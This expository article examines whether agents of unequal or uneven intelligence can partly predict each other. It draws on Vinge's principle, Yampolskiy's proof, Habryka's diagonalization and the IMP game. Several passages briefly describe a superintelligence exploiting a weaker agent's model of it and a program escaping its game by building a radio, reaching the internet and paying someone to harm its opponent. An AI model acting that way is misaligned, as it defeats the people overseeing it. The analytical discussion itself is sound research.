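# Partial mutual prediction between agents of unequal and uneven intelligence

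## What it means for one agent to predict another

Mutual prediction occurs when two agents each form expectations about what the other will do. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, so the pair may be two people, a dog and its owner, or a person and a chess program. Game theorists studied the subject early. In "fictitious play", a procedure from 1951, each player estimates the other's strategy from the frequencies of past moves. Artificial intelligence researchers came to it through chess and through programs that had to infer what a user wanted. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the methods that grew out of this work and defines a model of another agent broadly, as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction of some property of that agent.

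According to a common argument, a more intelligent agent can predict a less intelligent one, but not vice versa. The usual objection is that intelligence is made up of several abilities, which agents have to different degrees, so each may predict the other in some matters and fail in others.

Two colleagues can each predict some of what the other will do without being able to predict the other's whole week. Suppose Nadia keeps the accounts and Paul works in sales. After five years in the same office, Nadia knows that Paul will promise clients more than the budget allows, and that he drinks tea on cold mornings. Paul knows that Nadia will ask for a second quote before she signs anything, and he can usually tell from her first email of the day whether she will oppose him in the afternoon.

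### Four things to predict

One agent may predict another's next action, the probabilities of its possible actions, the outcome, or its goal. Nadia predicts an action when she expects Paul to take tea this morning. She predicts probabilities when she knows that he takes tea three days in five but not which three. If she expects him to win a contract, she predicts an outcome, and if she works out that he wants to run the sales department, she predicts a goal.

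An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Someone can know the exact odds for a fair die and still be unable to say how it will land. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on physics and free will, Aaronson (2013) points out that the atmosphere is chaotic, yet forecasters can arguably give very reliable probabilities for the weather. He reserves "Knightian" for a stronger unpredictability, where nobody can reliably state even the probabilities.

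An agent can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A beginner playing a chess champion can be almost certain of losing but have no idea how it will happen. Vinge's principle is the claim that, in domains too complex for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. It does not rule out predicting the result. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) offers a high jumper as an analogy. Anyone who knows that an athlete can clear two metres, and no more, can predict failure at three metres without knowing anything about the run-up.

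Two agents can predict each other's actions and still disagree about the outcomes. A commenter on *more on predicting agents*, a short blog post about what prediction requires, imagines Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict what the other will do, but each believes their own way works better, and only a trial would show who is right.

Knowing an agent's goals is also separable from predicting its actions. A reader of sbenthall's post *prediction and capacity to represent* (2014) commented that he can know when birds will migrate while knowing nothing about their insides. Nadia, by contrast, knows Paul's ambition but cannot tell whether he will pursue it by winning clients or by flattering the director.

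### How to score a prediction

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right. It means little without a baseline, the accuracy that a guesser could reach with no knowledge of the particular agent. The skill score combines the two:

skill score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The skill score divides the predictor's gain in accuracy over the baseline by the largest gain possible. In rock-paper-scissors, where each player shows one of three signs, someone who guesses at random names the opponent's sign correctly one time in three. Someone who gets 40% right has gained about 0.067 out of a possible 0.667, which is a skill score of 0.1. A score of 1 means predicting the right action every time, and a score below 0 is worse than guessing. Partial prediction falls between 0 and 1. It is better than a stated baseline, but not always or not in every domain.

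Small samples can mislead. In 30 rounds, 40% accuracy is 12 correct guesses. A blind guesser would average 10, and would get 12 or more over a quarter of the time. In 1,000 rounds, a blind guesser would be very unlikely to reach 40%.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose half of all mornings are cold, and Paul drinks tea on 90% of cold mornings and 30% of warm ones, and coffee otherwise. Nadia predicts "tea" when it is cold and "coffee" when it is warm, and she is right 80% of the time. Her skill score is 0.6 against a coin toss. The same predictions score only 0.5 against a newcomer who knows just that Paul mostly drinks tea, and so predicts "tea" every day and is right 60% of the time.

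Nadia could also state probabilities, 90% for tea on cold mornings and 30% on warm ones. A forecaster is calibrated when things she calls 90% likely happen about nine times in ten, and likewise for every other probability. But the newcomer can be perfectly calibrated by saying "60%" every morning, without knowing how one morning differs from the next. The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for tea, 0 for coffee), so lower is better. The newcomer scores 0.24 and Nadia 0.15.

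For someone who has to rely on an agent, knowing when it will fail may matter more than a high success rate. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable AI system whose failures depend on identifiable features of the task is easier to put to use than a more accurate one that fails without pattern, because people can plan around predictable failures.

### What a predictor needs

In his 2014 post, sbenthall wrote that to predict an agent, a predictor must be able to observe it and have the capacity to represent its internal structure. Commenters objected to the second condition. One wrote that he does not know how cars work, yet almost nothing his car does surprises him. The follow-up, *more on predicting agents*, opens with a concession and sets weaker conditions, requiring only observations of the agent and the capacity to model it accurately enough.

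The post illustrates capacity with polynomials. An agent acts according to a polynomial of degree k, and the predictor can represent polynomials up to degree j. If j is at least k, the predictor can in principle become perfectly accurate; if j is smaller, it will mostly be wrong. The predictor also needs enough observations, since it takes k + 1 points to determine a polynomial of degree k, and extra capacity can't make up for missing points. The sharp cutoff at j = k depends on requiring perfect accuracy, which the post does only for the sake of argument. A predictor whose model is too simple can still be useful near the cases it has already seen, just as a straight line approximates a gentle curve well over a short stretch.

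Dagon, a commenter on sbenthall's post, thought the better question was how large the model must be. A person may be their own best model, in which case a perfect predictor would have to be at least as complex as the person, or they may contain enough redundancy that a smaller model would do. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, pointed out that observational statistics are enough only for a predictor who never interacts with the agent. Nadia can learn Paul's tea habit by watching him, but to predict what he will do if she cuts his travel budget, she needs a model of how he responds to her. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that even without such a model, observations of a competent agent can support bounds on its behaviour in new conditions.

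Several limits on prediction have little to do with the predictor's intelligence. The predictor's speed relative to the agent's matters, because a forecast of Paul's opening offer is useless if it arrives after the offer. Access to information matters too, and a dull colleague who can read Paul's calendar will often predict him better than a brilliant one who cannot. Aaronson notes that a system may be unpredictable to one observer and perfectly predictable to another, and that it is unclear which interventions a predictor should be allowed, such as first replacing the neurons with equivalent microchips. Chance also limits prediction, whether the agent randomises on purpose or merely makes mistakes. Albrecht and Stone add that agents change. An agent that learns, particularly one that models the agents around it, may drop the habits that a good model of it relied on.

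The post on polynomials also suggests thinking of relative intelligence as one agent's ability to predict another. One commenter objected that, by this definition, nothing is smarter than a true random number generator, which is not intelligent at all. Another noted that a child who hears "two plus two" may answer "green", whereas an adult will say "four". The adult is more able but easier to predict, because the question has a right answer and the adult knows it.

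### Ranking agents and comparing profiles

To call one agent more intelligent than another is to place both on a line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model of intelligence and reject it. Its most explicit form is a measure by Legg and Hutter, which Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, set out as a sum over all computable environments:

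Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. The measure gives each agent a single score, which is incomputable because K is. The score also ignores computation time, so two agents that would act identically get the same result even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose its action. Schaul and colleagues propose a practical version with time limits and acknowledge that any single composite score needs a weight for each environment.

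When abilities are averaged into a single score, the weights can decide which agent ranks higher. Suppose Nadia rates 8 out of 10 at working with figures and 3 at reading people, while Paul rates 4 and 6. With equal weights, she averages 5.5 and he averages 5. If reading people counts double, she falls to about 4.7 and he rises to about 5.3. A capability profile avoids the need to choose weights by listing the level of each ability separately. One agent then dominates another if it is at least as good in every ability and better in at least one. Neither Nadia nor Paul dominates the other. A third colleague who rated 9 and 7 would dominate both, and would average higher than either under any positive weights.

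Ordinary talk about strength works the same way. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* says that Mike Tyson is stronger than the blogger's grandmother on every test anyone would think of, so nobody asks which test is meant. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may depend on the test.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that most comparisons between humans and machines are of the second sort. They argue that any formula that gives a system an exact level of general intelligence will have a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure. Prunty and colleagues profile AI systems on 18 capabilities, including working memory and theory of mind (the ability to infer what others think), and rate test questions from 0 to 5 by how much of each capability they demand. The profiles of the six systems they studied varied more between capabilities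 than between model families. Still, a single number may lose less information than this suggests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each AI model one capability score and finds that it predicts results on most tests well, even though one model can be better than another at coding but worse at interpreting images. Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the general factor, the single statistical component that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different abilities.

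An agent's ability to predict another particular agent can also vary by domain. Suppose that Nadia predicts Paul's position in budget meetings with a skill score of 0.5, and he predicts hers with a score of 0.2. In discussions about hiring, her score is 0.1 and his is 0.4. The balance of prediction, which is how well one agent predicts the other compared with the reverse, favours Nadia in budget meetings and Paul in hiring discussions. It is defined only for a specified domain and time.

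### Zero-sum games and mixed strategies

The balance matters most in zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. In matching pennies, a simple example, two players called Even and Odd each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them together. Even keeps both pennies if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ. If Even has a habit that lets Odd guess Even's choice 60% of the time (a skill score of 0.2), Odd wins a fifth of a penny per round on average.

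An agent can defend against prediction with a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as one half each in matching pennies or one third each in rock-paper-scissors. Even an opponent that knows these probabilities exactly will have a skill score of zero for the next action, however intelligent it is. But an agent that randomises this way also gives up the chance to exploit its opponent's habits. The protection also depends on the source of randomness. An agent without a true source can compute pseudorandom numbers that take a lot of computation to reproduce, as a commenter on *more on predicting agents* suggests, but a rival with enough computing power may still reproduce them.

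### Three views of who can predict whom

One view is that the more intelligent agent predicts the less intelligent one and remains unpredictable to it. *Diagonalization* (Habryka, 2025) describes the extreme case, an agent that can easily predict everything the other will do, including how it will react to being predicted. A second view, which a commenter suggested to Habryka, is that the limit on prediction is logical, because prediction fails when an agent uses a prediction of its own action, or a model of the predictor, to act differently than predicted. This failure doesn't show which agent is more intelligent. A third view is that prediction comes in degrees and varies by domain, so two agents with uneven abilities can each partly predict the other.

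## The view that the more capable agent predicts and is not predicted

The ranking view is that the stronger agent can predict the weaker one but the weaker one cannot predict the stronger. Most of the published argument is about the weaker agent's failure, and it began with a difficulty in writing fiction.

### From Vinge's law to Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, reprints Vinge's account. Vinge concluded that authors should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only when they are children, disguised or senile.

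Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, restated the lesson as Vinge's law, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how a smarter character would really think, the author would have to be that smart too. Yudkowsky says authors can partly cheat by planting useful objects in earlier chapters, choosing only puzzles that the character can solve, or decreeing that a promising idea works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so a mind that thinks faster is easier to depict than one that thinks better.

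Vinge's principle applies the same idea to real agents. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues for it using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If Nadia could name Deep Blue's move in every position, she could make those moves herself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. She doesn't play that well, so she can't always name its move. By making a program that played better than they did, Deep Blue's builders also gave up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

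The strength of this argument is that it needs no theory of how anyone thinks about chess, because anyone who could predict a player's moves could play as well as that player. But it supports only half of the ranking view, because it doesn't show that Deep Blue could predict Nadia. Such a program looks for moves that hold up against the best replies it can find, so it can beat her without predicting what she in particular will do.

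### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Vinge thought that once greater intelligences existed, the world would pass beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky's claim is more modest. In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an observer becomes less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome as the program becomes more intelligent. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not predict its next move, but they knew it would steer the game towards a win. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* dates Yudkowsky's post on the subject to October 2008 and summarises his point that creative surprises are nothing like noise.

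In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what a weak player believes when she believes that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". In any given position, she predicts either man's move by looking for the best move she can find. Believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change those predictions, but it does lead her to expect him to win. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. If the friend wants her to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets, the passenger can predict that they will reach the airport even though she can't predict any of the turns.

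A commenter on the post replied that this is normal for any control system. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but nobody can predict when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many people will be there. Yet the thermostat is not more intelligent than the people in the room. A predictable result reached by unpredictable steps is therefore evidence that something is steering towards the result, but not that it is smarter than the observer. The two cases also differ in why the observer is uncertain. The people in the room lack information about the weather, whereas Nadia can see the whole chessboard but lacks the ability to work out the best move, which is the kind of uncertainty Vinge's principle concerns.

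### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Nadia can always give a calibrated forecast of Deep Blue's next move, even if that means assigning 5% to each of 20 legal moves. Arbital introduces RandomBlue, an imaginary player that draws each move at random from Nadia's forecast of Deep Blue. If she gives a knight move a 60% chance, RandomBlue plays it 60% of the time. Her forecasts for the two players are therefore identical in every position, but she expects to do much worse against Deep Blue.

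Suppose that in each position Nadia assigns a total probability of 10% to moves that look like blunders to her. If she is calibrated, Deep Blue plays such moves about one time in ten, but almost always when they are better than they look. RandomBlue plays them just as often, whether or not they are good. In a game of 40 moves it will play about four, and most of them will be real blunders.

A surprising move is therefore bad news for Nadia if Deep Blue makes it and good news if RandomBlue does. Deep Blue must have rated the move above the one she expected, so it probably found something she missed. RandomBlue chose the move at random, and she had good reason to think it poor, so she can expect to win sooner.

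Arbital attributes the gap to Nadia's limited computing power. If she could work out every consequence of every move, her beliefs about the result would follow from her beliefs about the moves. She can't, but she knows that Deep Blue's choices depend on how good the moves are, and a list of probabilities for each position doesn't capture that. Her predictions about the result can still be excellent. If she says that Deep Blue will beat her and is right 99% of the time, she has a skill score of 0.98 against a coin toss.

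### Efficiency relative to an observer

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes the stronger agent's advantage in terms of its mistakes. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict. For beliefs, this means the observer can't tell in advance which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but no human should expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to correct the figure. For actions, efficiency means the agent's strategy serves its goals at least as well as the best strategy the observer can think of.

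An ordinary chess player should treat a modern chess program as efficient. If one of its moves looks like a mistake, the player should assume it is good. When Arbital's entry was written, a grandmaster with hours to think could not make the same assumption, because the programs of the time still made some real mistakes. The entry adds that efficient agents were unknown outside very narrow domains.

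The gap can be wider still when an agent wins by using facts the observer doesn't know, a case Yudkowsky (2015) considers in *Cognitive uncontainability*. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might have understood a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. An observer in that position can't list the agent's good options, let alone predict which one it will choose.

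Efficiency does, however, let a weaker observer make some predictions. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and someone claims it will follow a plan that yields a million. If the observer can think of a plan that yields two million, she can predict that the machine will reject the first plan, unless one of the two is much better or worse than it looks. She may have no idea what it will do instead. But if she can rule out five of ten plausible plans this way, a blind guess among the rest is right 20% of the time instead of 10%, for a skill score of 0.11.

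### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument about copying moves into a formal claim. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its ultimate goals. His proof, in slightly different words, goes as follows:

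1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof makes the assumptions of the Deep Blue argument easier to see. In chess, anyone who knows the right move can make it, since moving a piece takes no special talent. But Paul might predict exactly which notes a concert pianist will play without being able to play them. The step from "can make the same decisions" to "is as smart" also assumes that intelligence consists in the decisions an agent can produce, however it produces them.

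Yampolskiy adds a rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He measures surprise by how far an observation shifts the predictor's beliefs. The rule doesn't follow from the proof, which contains no quantities, and it has clear exceptions. Yudkowsky points out, in a passage Yampolskiy himself quotes, that an AI less competent than a human overall may still be unpredictable if it looks for solutions where humans find it hard to look. An agent that keeps surprising an observer may therefore be different from the observer without being smarter.

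### Strict competence

Habryka's definition in *Diagonalization* is based on the stronger agent's success, rather than the weaker agent's failure as in the copying argument. He calls an agent "strictly more competent" than another if it can predict the other completely, including its reactions, with little effort. In the limit, this means it can make such predictions as often as it likes.

Suppose Paul stood in this relation to Nadia and wanted a bigger travel budget. He could try out every possible request in his head and foresee her answer, her second thoughts, and what she would do if she suspected a ploy. He would then make the request that would get him the most money. If she tried to predict him, he would foresee the model she would build and exploit its flaws. To Paul, she would be part of the environment, like the weather. Habryka thinks the best she could do is assume that Paul will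 make the strongest possible reply to anything she does, and pick the option whose worst case is least bad.

The definition describes what complete superiority would be, but does not show that any two agents stand in this relation. Habryka calls the requirement that prediction take little computation quite extreme and admits that it runs into the limits of what can be computed. In a realistic conflict, he writes, the stronger agent has to learn about the other's inner workings, extract predictions from a model, and find the inputs that reliably produce the behaviour it wants. It can fail at any of these steps. When a commenter objected that there is probably no useful ordering of agents by size, Habryka replied that he had not meant to establish a strict one.

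### The polynomial model

*more on predicting agents* gives the ranking view a simple mathematical form. In its polynomial model, exact prediction is possible in principle when the predictor's degree is at least the agent's. The post suggests that an agent could gain a decisive advantage in a conflict if it could predict its rival but the rival could not predict it.

Two agents in the model have four numbers between them, because each has a capacity for modelling (j) and a complexity of behaviour (k). The ranking view is right if each agent's behaviour is exactly as complex as the most complex model it can build, so that j equals k. The agent with the higher degree then predicts the other and remains unpredictable to it. If j and k come apart, other patterns are possible:

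| Agent A | Agent B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| j = 5, k = 5 | j = 3, k = 3 | A predicts B, but B cannot predict A |
| j = 5, k = 2 | j = 3, k = 4 | Each predicts the other |
| j = 3, k = 5 | j = 4, k = 6 | Neither predicts the other |

In the second row, A can build more complex models than B can, but A's behavior is simpler than B's. This is common in people. Nadia may have an elaborate theory of what drives Paul and still eat the same lunch every day.

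*The Ammann Hypothesis*, a post on free will and self-prediction, describes a more extreme separation, in which only a model with infinitely many states can optimally predict a very simple source of symbols. One example is a machine with two hidden states, "calm" and "ready". When it is calm, it always prints 1, then becomes ready half the time. When it is ready, it either prints 1 and stays ready or prints 0 and becomes calm, with equal probability. An observer who has just seen a 0 knows that the machine is calm. After one further 1, the probability that it is ready is 1/2. After two it is 2/3, after three it is 3/4, and so on without ever repeating. To make the best possible forecast, the observer has to count the 1s since the last 0, however many there are, although the machine has only two states.

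So predicting an agent can take much more capacity than being that agent. This makes exact prediction harder even for a more intelligent predictor, but partial prediction is affected much less. For example, an observer who stops counting after ten 1s in a row will give the next 0 a probability of about 45%, when the true figure is between 45% and 50%.

### From exact to partial prediction

Yampolskiy writes that a lower intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. The word "all" is essential, because the lower intelligence might still predict most of them. Suppose Nadia could correctly predict 90% of Deep Blue's moves. If her errors were independent, she would have only about a 1.5% chance of getting every move right in a 40-move game, yet her skill score would be 0.89 against a blind guess among 20 legal moves. She could still be the weaker player. If she played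 the moves she predicted, about four in each game would differ from Deep Blue's, and in chess one bad move can be enough to lose.

The copying argument does set a looser limit on partial prediction. If Nadia used her forecasts as moves, the result could not be better chess than she is able to play. She could still predict many of a stronger player's moves, because many moves in a chess game are recaptures or escapes from check, which a weak player will find about as easily as a strong one. How close weaker agents actually come to this limit has to be measured.

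Vinge's principle also doesn't apply in domains where perfect play is possible. In tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategies can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. But even a perfect player can't deduce where another perfect player will start, because every opening move leads to a draw if both sides play well. Yudkowsky adds that a simple game stays simple only if the agent is confined to it. His example is a program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

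### Predicting with a copy or by hand

A reader of Arbital asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all of its calculations on paper. This is possible in principle, though the reader conceded that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. At one position a minute, without sleep, a person would need about 380 years to check 200 million positions, roughly the number Deep Blue examined in a second. Running the same program on an identical computer would be far more practical. So would using a record of an earlier game, if the program always answers the same moves in the same way. Anyone who repeats the losing side's moves could then predict each reply without understanding it.

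Holders of the view can answer that Arbital's statement of the principle covers only prediction "without machine aid". In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story that argues for the possibility of superintelligence, Yudkowsky also distinguishes simulating a mind from understanding it. An immortal human could simulate a large AI model with pen and paper without coming to understand its reasoning. Likewise, an immortal dog that had learned to simulate a chess player's neurons would not need to learn chess.

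This answer protects the principle but creates a problem for Yampolskiy's proof. The person with the copy can name every decision of the superintelligence and, given enough time, make the same decisions. If that makes the person as smart as the superintelligence, then being smart depends on an agent's tools and time as well as its mind, and a weak agent could become smarter by buying a computer. If it doesn't, then making the same decisions as the superintelligence doesn't make an agent as smart, and the proof fails at its third step. The proof works only if "predict" means predicting unaided and in time, which Yampolskiy doesn't say.

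### Smarter in which domain?

The proof also treats "smarter than any person" as a position on a single scale. If it means that the superintelligence dominates every person, the argument still has to be made separately for each domain, because the superintelligence may only be equal in some of them. If it means only a higher overall score, some person may be better in some domains. If Nadia could predict all of Paul's pricing decisions exactly, that would show that she can price as well as he can, but not that she can win over a client. A commenter on Arbital's entry on efficiency similarly said that the concept roughly means being smarter in every way, while people usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways. The reply was that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power, though people often assume more of it than their conclusions need.

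*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* contains a longer defence of ranking. Its main character, Mr. Humman, is a small-town chess player who insists that good players merely have different strengths. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master with an Elo rating of 2400. Elo ratings turn the gap between two players into an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

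Here the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. To expect 40%, Humman would need a rating of about 2330, and his is far lower. Tessa, who points this out, agrees that chess ability is not a single number inside anyone's head. She asks him to imagine an arrow for each chess position, pointing to the player whose likely move is better. The arrows don't all point to the same player, but if 90% of them do, one number will predict the results very well.

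That is a good defence of ranking chess players by strength. It doesn't show that the same ranking holds for prediction, because Elo ratings are based on who wins, not on who foresaw whose moves. The master himself limits his claim to chess, telling Humman that he surely knows many things the master does not. When Humman declares that intelligence is not a single line, Tessa goes further than the master and asks whether there is then no sense in which Humman is smarter than a squirrel. The question is fair, and it shows that some agents can be ranked. But a human and a squirrel are so far apart that the comparison gives much less guidance about two agents that are each well ahead of the other in something.

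Vinge's principle is hard to dispute if it is limited to exact, unaided prediction within a single domain, but that version allows a great deal of partial prediction. Yampolskiy agrees that unpredictability does not rule out better-than-random prediction, though he says it limits how good the prediction can be, especially for a superintelligence in a new domain. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing agents would be partly predictable from economic rationality. He also quotes Michael Nielsen, who proposes using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. Neither proposal requires predicting a superintelligence's next action, but Bostrom's forecasts depend on what it would want, and Nielsen's depend on how much of physics humans already have right.

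## The view that the limit comes from defiance, not from a gap in intelligence

A prediction can fail even when the predictor is as intelligent as the other agent, or more so, if the other agent learns of the prediction and acts to falsify it. Vinge's principle, by contrast, explains failed predictions by a gap in ability. Suppose Nadia tells Paul that he will order tea, and Paul, in a contrary mood, orders coffee. He needs hardly any intelligence to do this. A cleverer Nadia would do no better, because if she had said coffee, he would have ordered tea.

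### Two perfect players of rock-paper-scissors

*Diagonalization* uses rock-paper-scissors to show that two opponents cannot both predict each other perfectly and both act on their predictions. If Nadia and Paul each knew what the other would show, and each showed the sign that beats it, then each would beat the other, which is impossible.

1. Nadia predicts that Paul will show rock, so she shows paper.
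2. Paul predicts her paper, so he shows scissors.
3. Nadia's prediction was therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that she predicts perfectly.

The same thing happens whichever sign Nadia expects:

| Nadia expects Paul to show | She shows | Paul, expecting that, shows |
|---|---|---|
| rock | paper | scissors |
| paper | scissors | rock |
| scissors | rock | paper |

The contradiction disappears if either player stops trying to win. If Paul shows rock every time out of boredom, Nadia can predict his rock and he can predict her paper, and both are right in every round. The argument also doesn't depend on how intelligent the players are, so it applies equally to two children and to two superintelligences.

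### The diagonal argument

This is a version of the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor used to prove that no list can contain every real number. Given any list of endless decimals, he built a new number that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it cannot be on the list.

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) applies the idea to agents and predictors, beginning with the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a predictor could always decide correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no predictor can be right about every program. It is still often possible to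 prove that a particular program stops.

Defiance can take a lot of ability or almost none, depending on how the agent learns the prediction. If Paul has to work out Nadia's prediction, he must be able to reproduce her reasoning, which is why Vladimir_Nesov requires the defiant agent to have enough computing power to simulate the predictor. But if she reads the prediction out to him, he only has to reverse it. A lamp that turns on when someone types "off", and turns off when someone types "on", would make any forecast typed into it wrong.

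A commenter on *Diagonalization* described the problem in terms of fixed points. An agent's reaction to predictions is a function that takes a prediction as input and gives an action as output. An announced prediction can come true only if the function has a fixed point, an input that equals its output. When Paul is in a contrary mood, he chooses coffee if told "tea" and tea if told "coffee", so his reaction has no fixed point. Other reactions have one. For example, if Paul always requests $1,000 plus half of whatever travel request Nadia predicts, he will request exactly $2,000 when she announces $2,000. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, likewise rejects an earlier claim that a prediction cannot account for the effect of its subject learning it, and points out that adaptive control theory deals with such effects.

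### No endless regress and no ordering by size

In an earlier wording of the argument, Habryka said that two agents cannot both predict each other. Vladimir_Nesov pointed out in the comments that this follows only if one of them acts contrary to the other's prediction, and that without such defiance there may be no problem.

Agents can reason about each other without simulation, just as a mathematician can prove something about all even numbers without checking each one. This avoids the supposed problem of an endless regress, which would arise if Nadia and Paul each predicted the other by running a complete simulation, because her simulation of him would contain his simulation of her, and so on. The comment's illustration is a Python program that prints a Java program, which in turn prints the Python program, so that each contains everything needed to produce the other although neither is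 bigger.

Defiance also doesn't show which agent is bigger, since an agent can defy even its own predictions of itself. Vladimir_Nesov explains why it might want to. An agent might choose by proving statements of the form "if I do this, that will follow". In ordinary logic, such a statement is true whenever its first half is false. If Paul could prove that he will not take the train, he could also prove "if I take the train, I will be sacked", and he might avoid the train because of this worthless deduction.

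The remedy is a rule that if Paul ever proves he will not take some action, he takes it at once. As long as his reasoning is sound, he will never find such a proof, because the rule would make its conclusion false. For the same reason, a careful predictor facing a defiant agent will often give no answer instead of a wrong one.

### Scriven's defiant subject

*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces the contest between a predictor and an avoider to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who used it in 1965 to argue that human behaviour is inherently unpredictable. Scriven imagined a person whose strongest wish is to avoid being predicted. However great the predictor's knowledge and calculating ability, the avoider could have the same. The avoider could then repeat the predictor's calculation and do something other than what it predicts.

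David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both parties could finish their calculations. The avoider must complete the predictor's calculation before acting on it, so the avoider needs more time than the predictor. But the predictor must follow the avoider's calculation to its end, so the predictor needs more time than the avoider. Either party can have enough time to deal with a particular opponent, but no amount of time is enough for both.

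This reply weakens Scriven's conclusion and makes ability relevant again. If the avoider has to work out the prediction unaided, the side that can complete the longer calculation wins. Winning therefore depends on time and computing power, which are only part of intelligence.

Brand and Dowe turned the contest into a repeated game of matching pennies between computer programs. A copier plays Even's part, an evader plays Odd's, and both know all earlier results. Suppose first that every program must give an answer in finite time. A copier with a list of possible opponents can play whatever the first program on it would play, and move on to the next program after each mistake. If the evader's program is number 50 on the list, the copier makes at most about 50 mistakes and then wins every round.

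An evader can use the same method and reverse each answer, if its own list includes the copier's program. Whatever strategy one side adopts, the other can find a longer list that beats it almost all the time. So for any pair of strategies, at least one player can gain by changing only its own, which means the game has no Nash equilibrium.

If a program can answer "yes" by stopping and "no" by running forever, the two roles are no longer equal, and the predictor has the advantage over the defiant agent. The predictor, as the copier, can win by running the other program and stopping when it stops. The defiant agent, as the evader, would have to stop exactly when the other program never will, and it can't confirm this by running that program.

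### Alice's sealed envelope

To defy a prediction, an agent needs access to it, and the predictor can often withhold that access. Aaronson argues that the impossibility of telling people their own future choices can't stop one person, Alice, from predicting another, Bob. Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has. In complexity theory, for example, a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps.

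Alice must not tell Bob her prediction before he acts, but she can prove afterwards that she knew what he would do. She can put the prediction in a sealed envelope for him to open later, or send it to him encrypted and give him the key once he has chosen. Aaronson therefore sets computational obstacles aside and asks whether the laws of physics would let Alice gather enough information about Bob.

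Alice's need for more power than Bob doesn't establish the ranking view, because she only has to match the computation he puts into the choice she is predicting. If Bob is deciding what to drink, that may be very little. Bob can predict Alice's drink in the same way, even if she has far more computing power than he does, as long as she doesn't use it to choose drinks, so the predictions in both envelopes can be right.

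### What Wolpert proved

Wolpert studied what a physical device can find out about a universe that contains it. He describes an inference device by its setup and its conclusion. The setup is how someone configures the device, including the yes-or-no question it has to answer, and the conclusion is its answer. A device "weakly infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. The definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction, and sets no limit on computing power.

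For any device, there is something it cannot infer. A simple example is the question "Will your answer to this question be no?", to which "yes" and "no" are both wrong. Programming the device with the correct answer in advance doesn't help, because it still has to state a conclusion. Wolpert had already used an earlier version of the framework in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II* to argue that no computer can be sure of predicting every outside system before the event. These results hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics.

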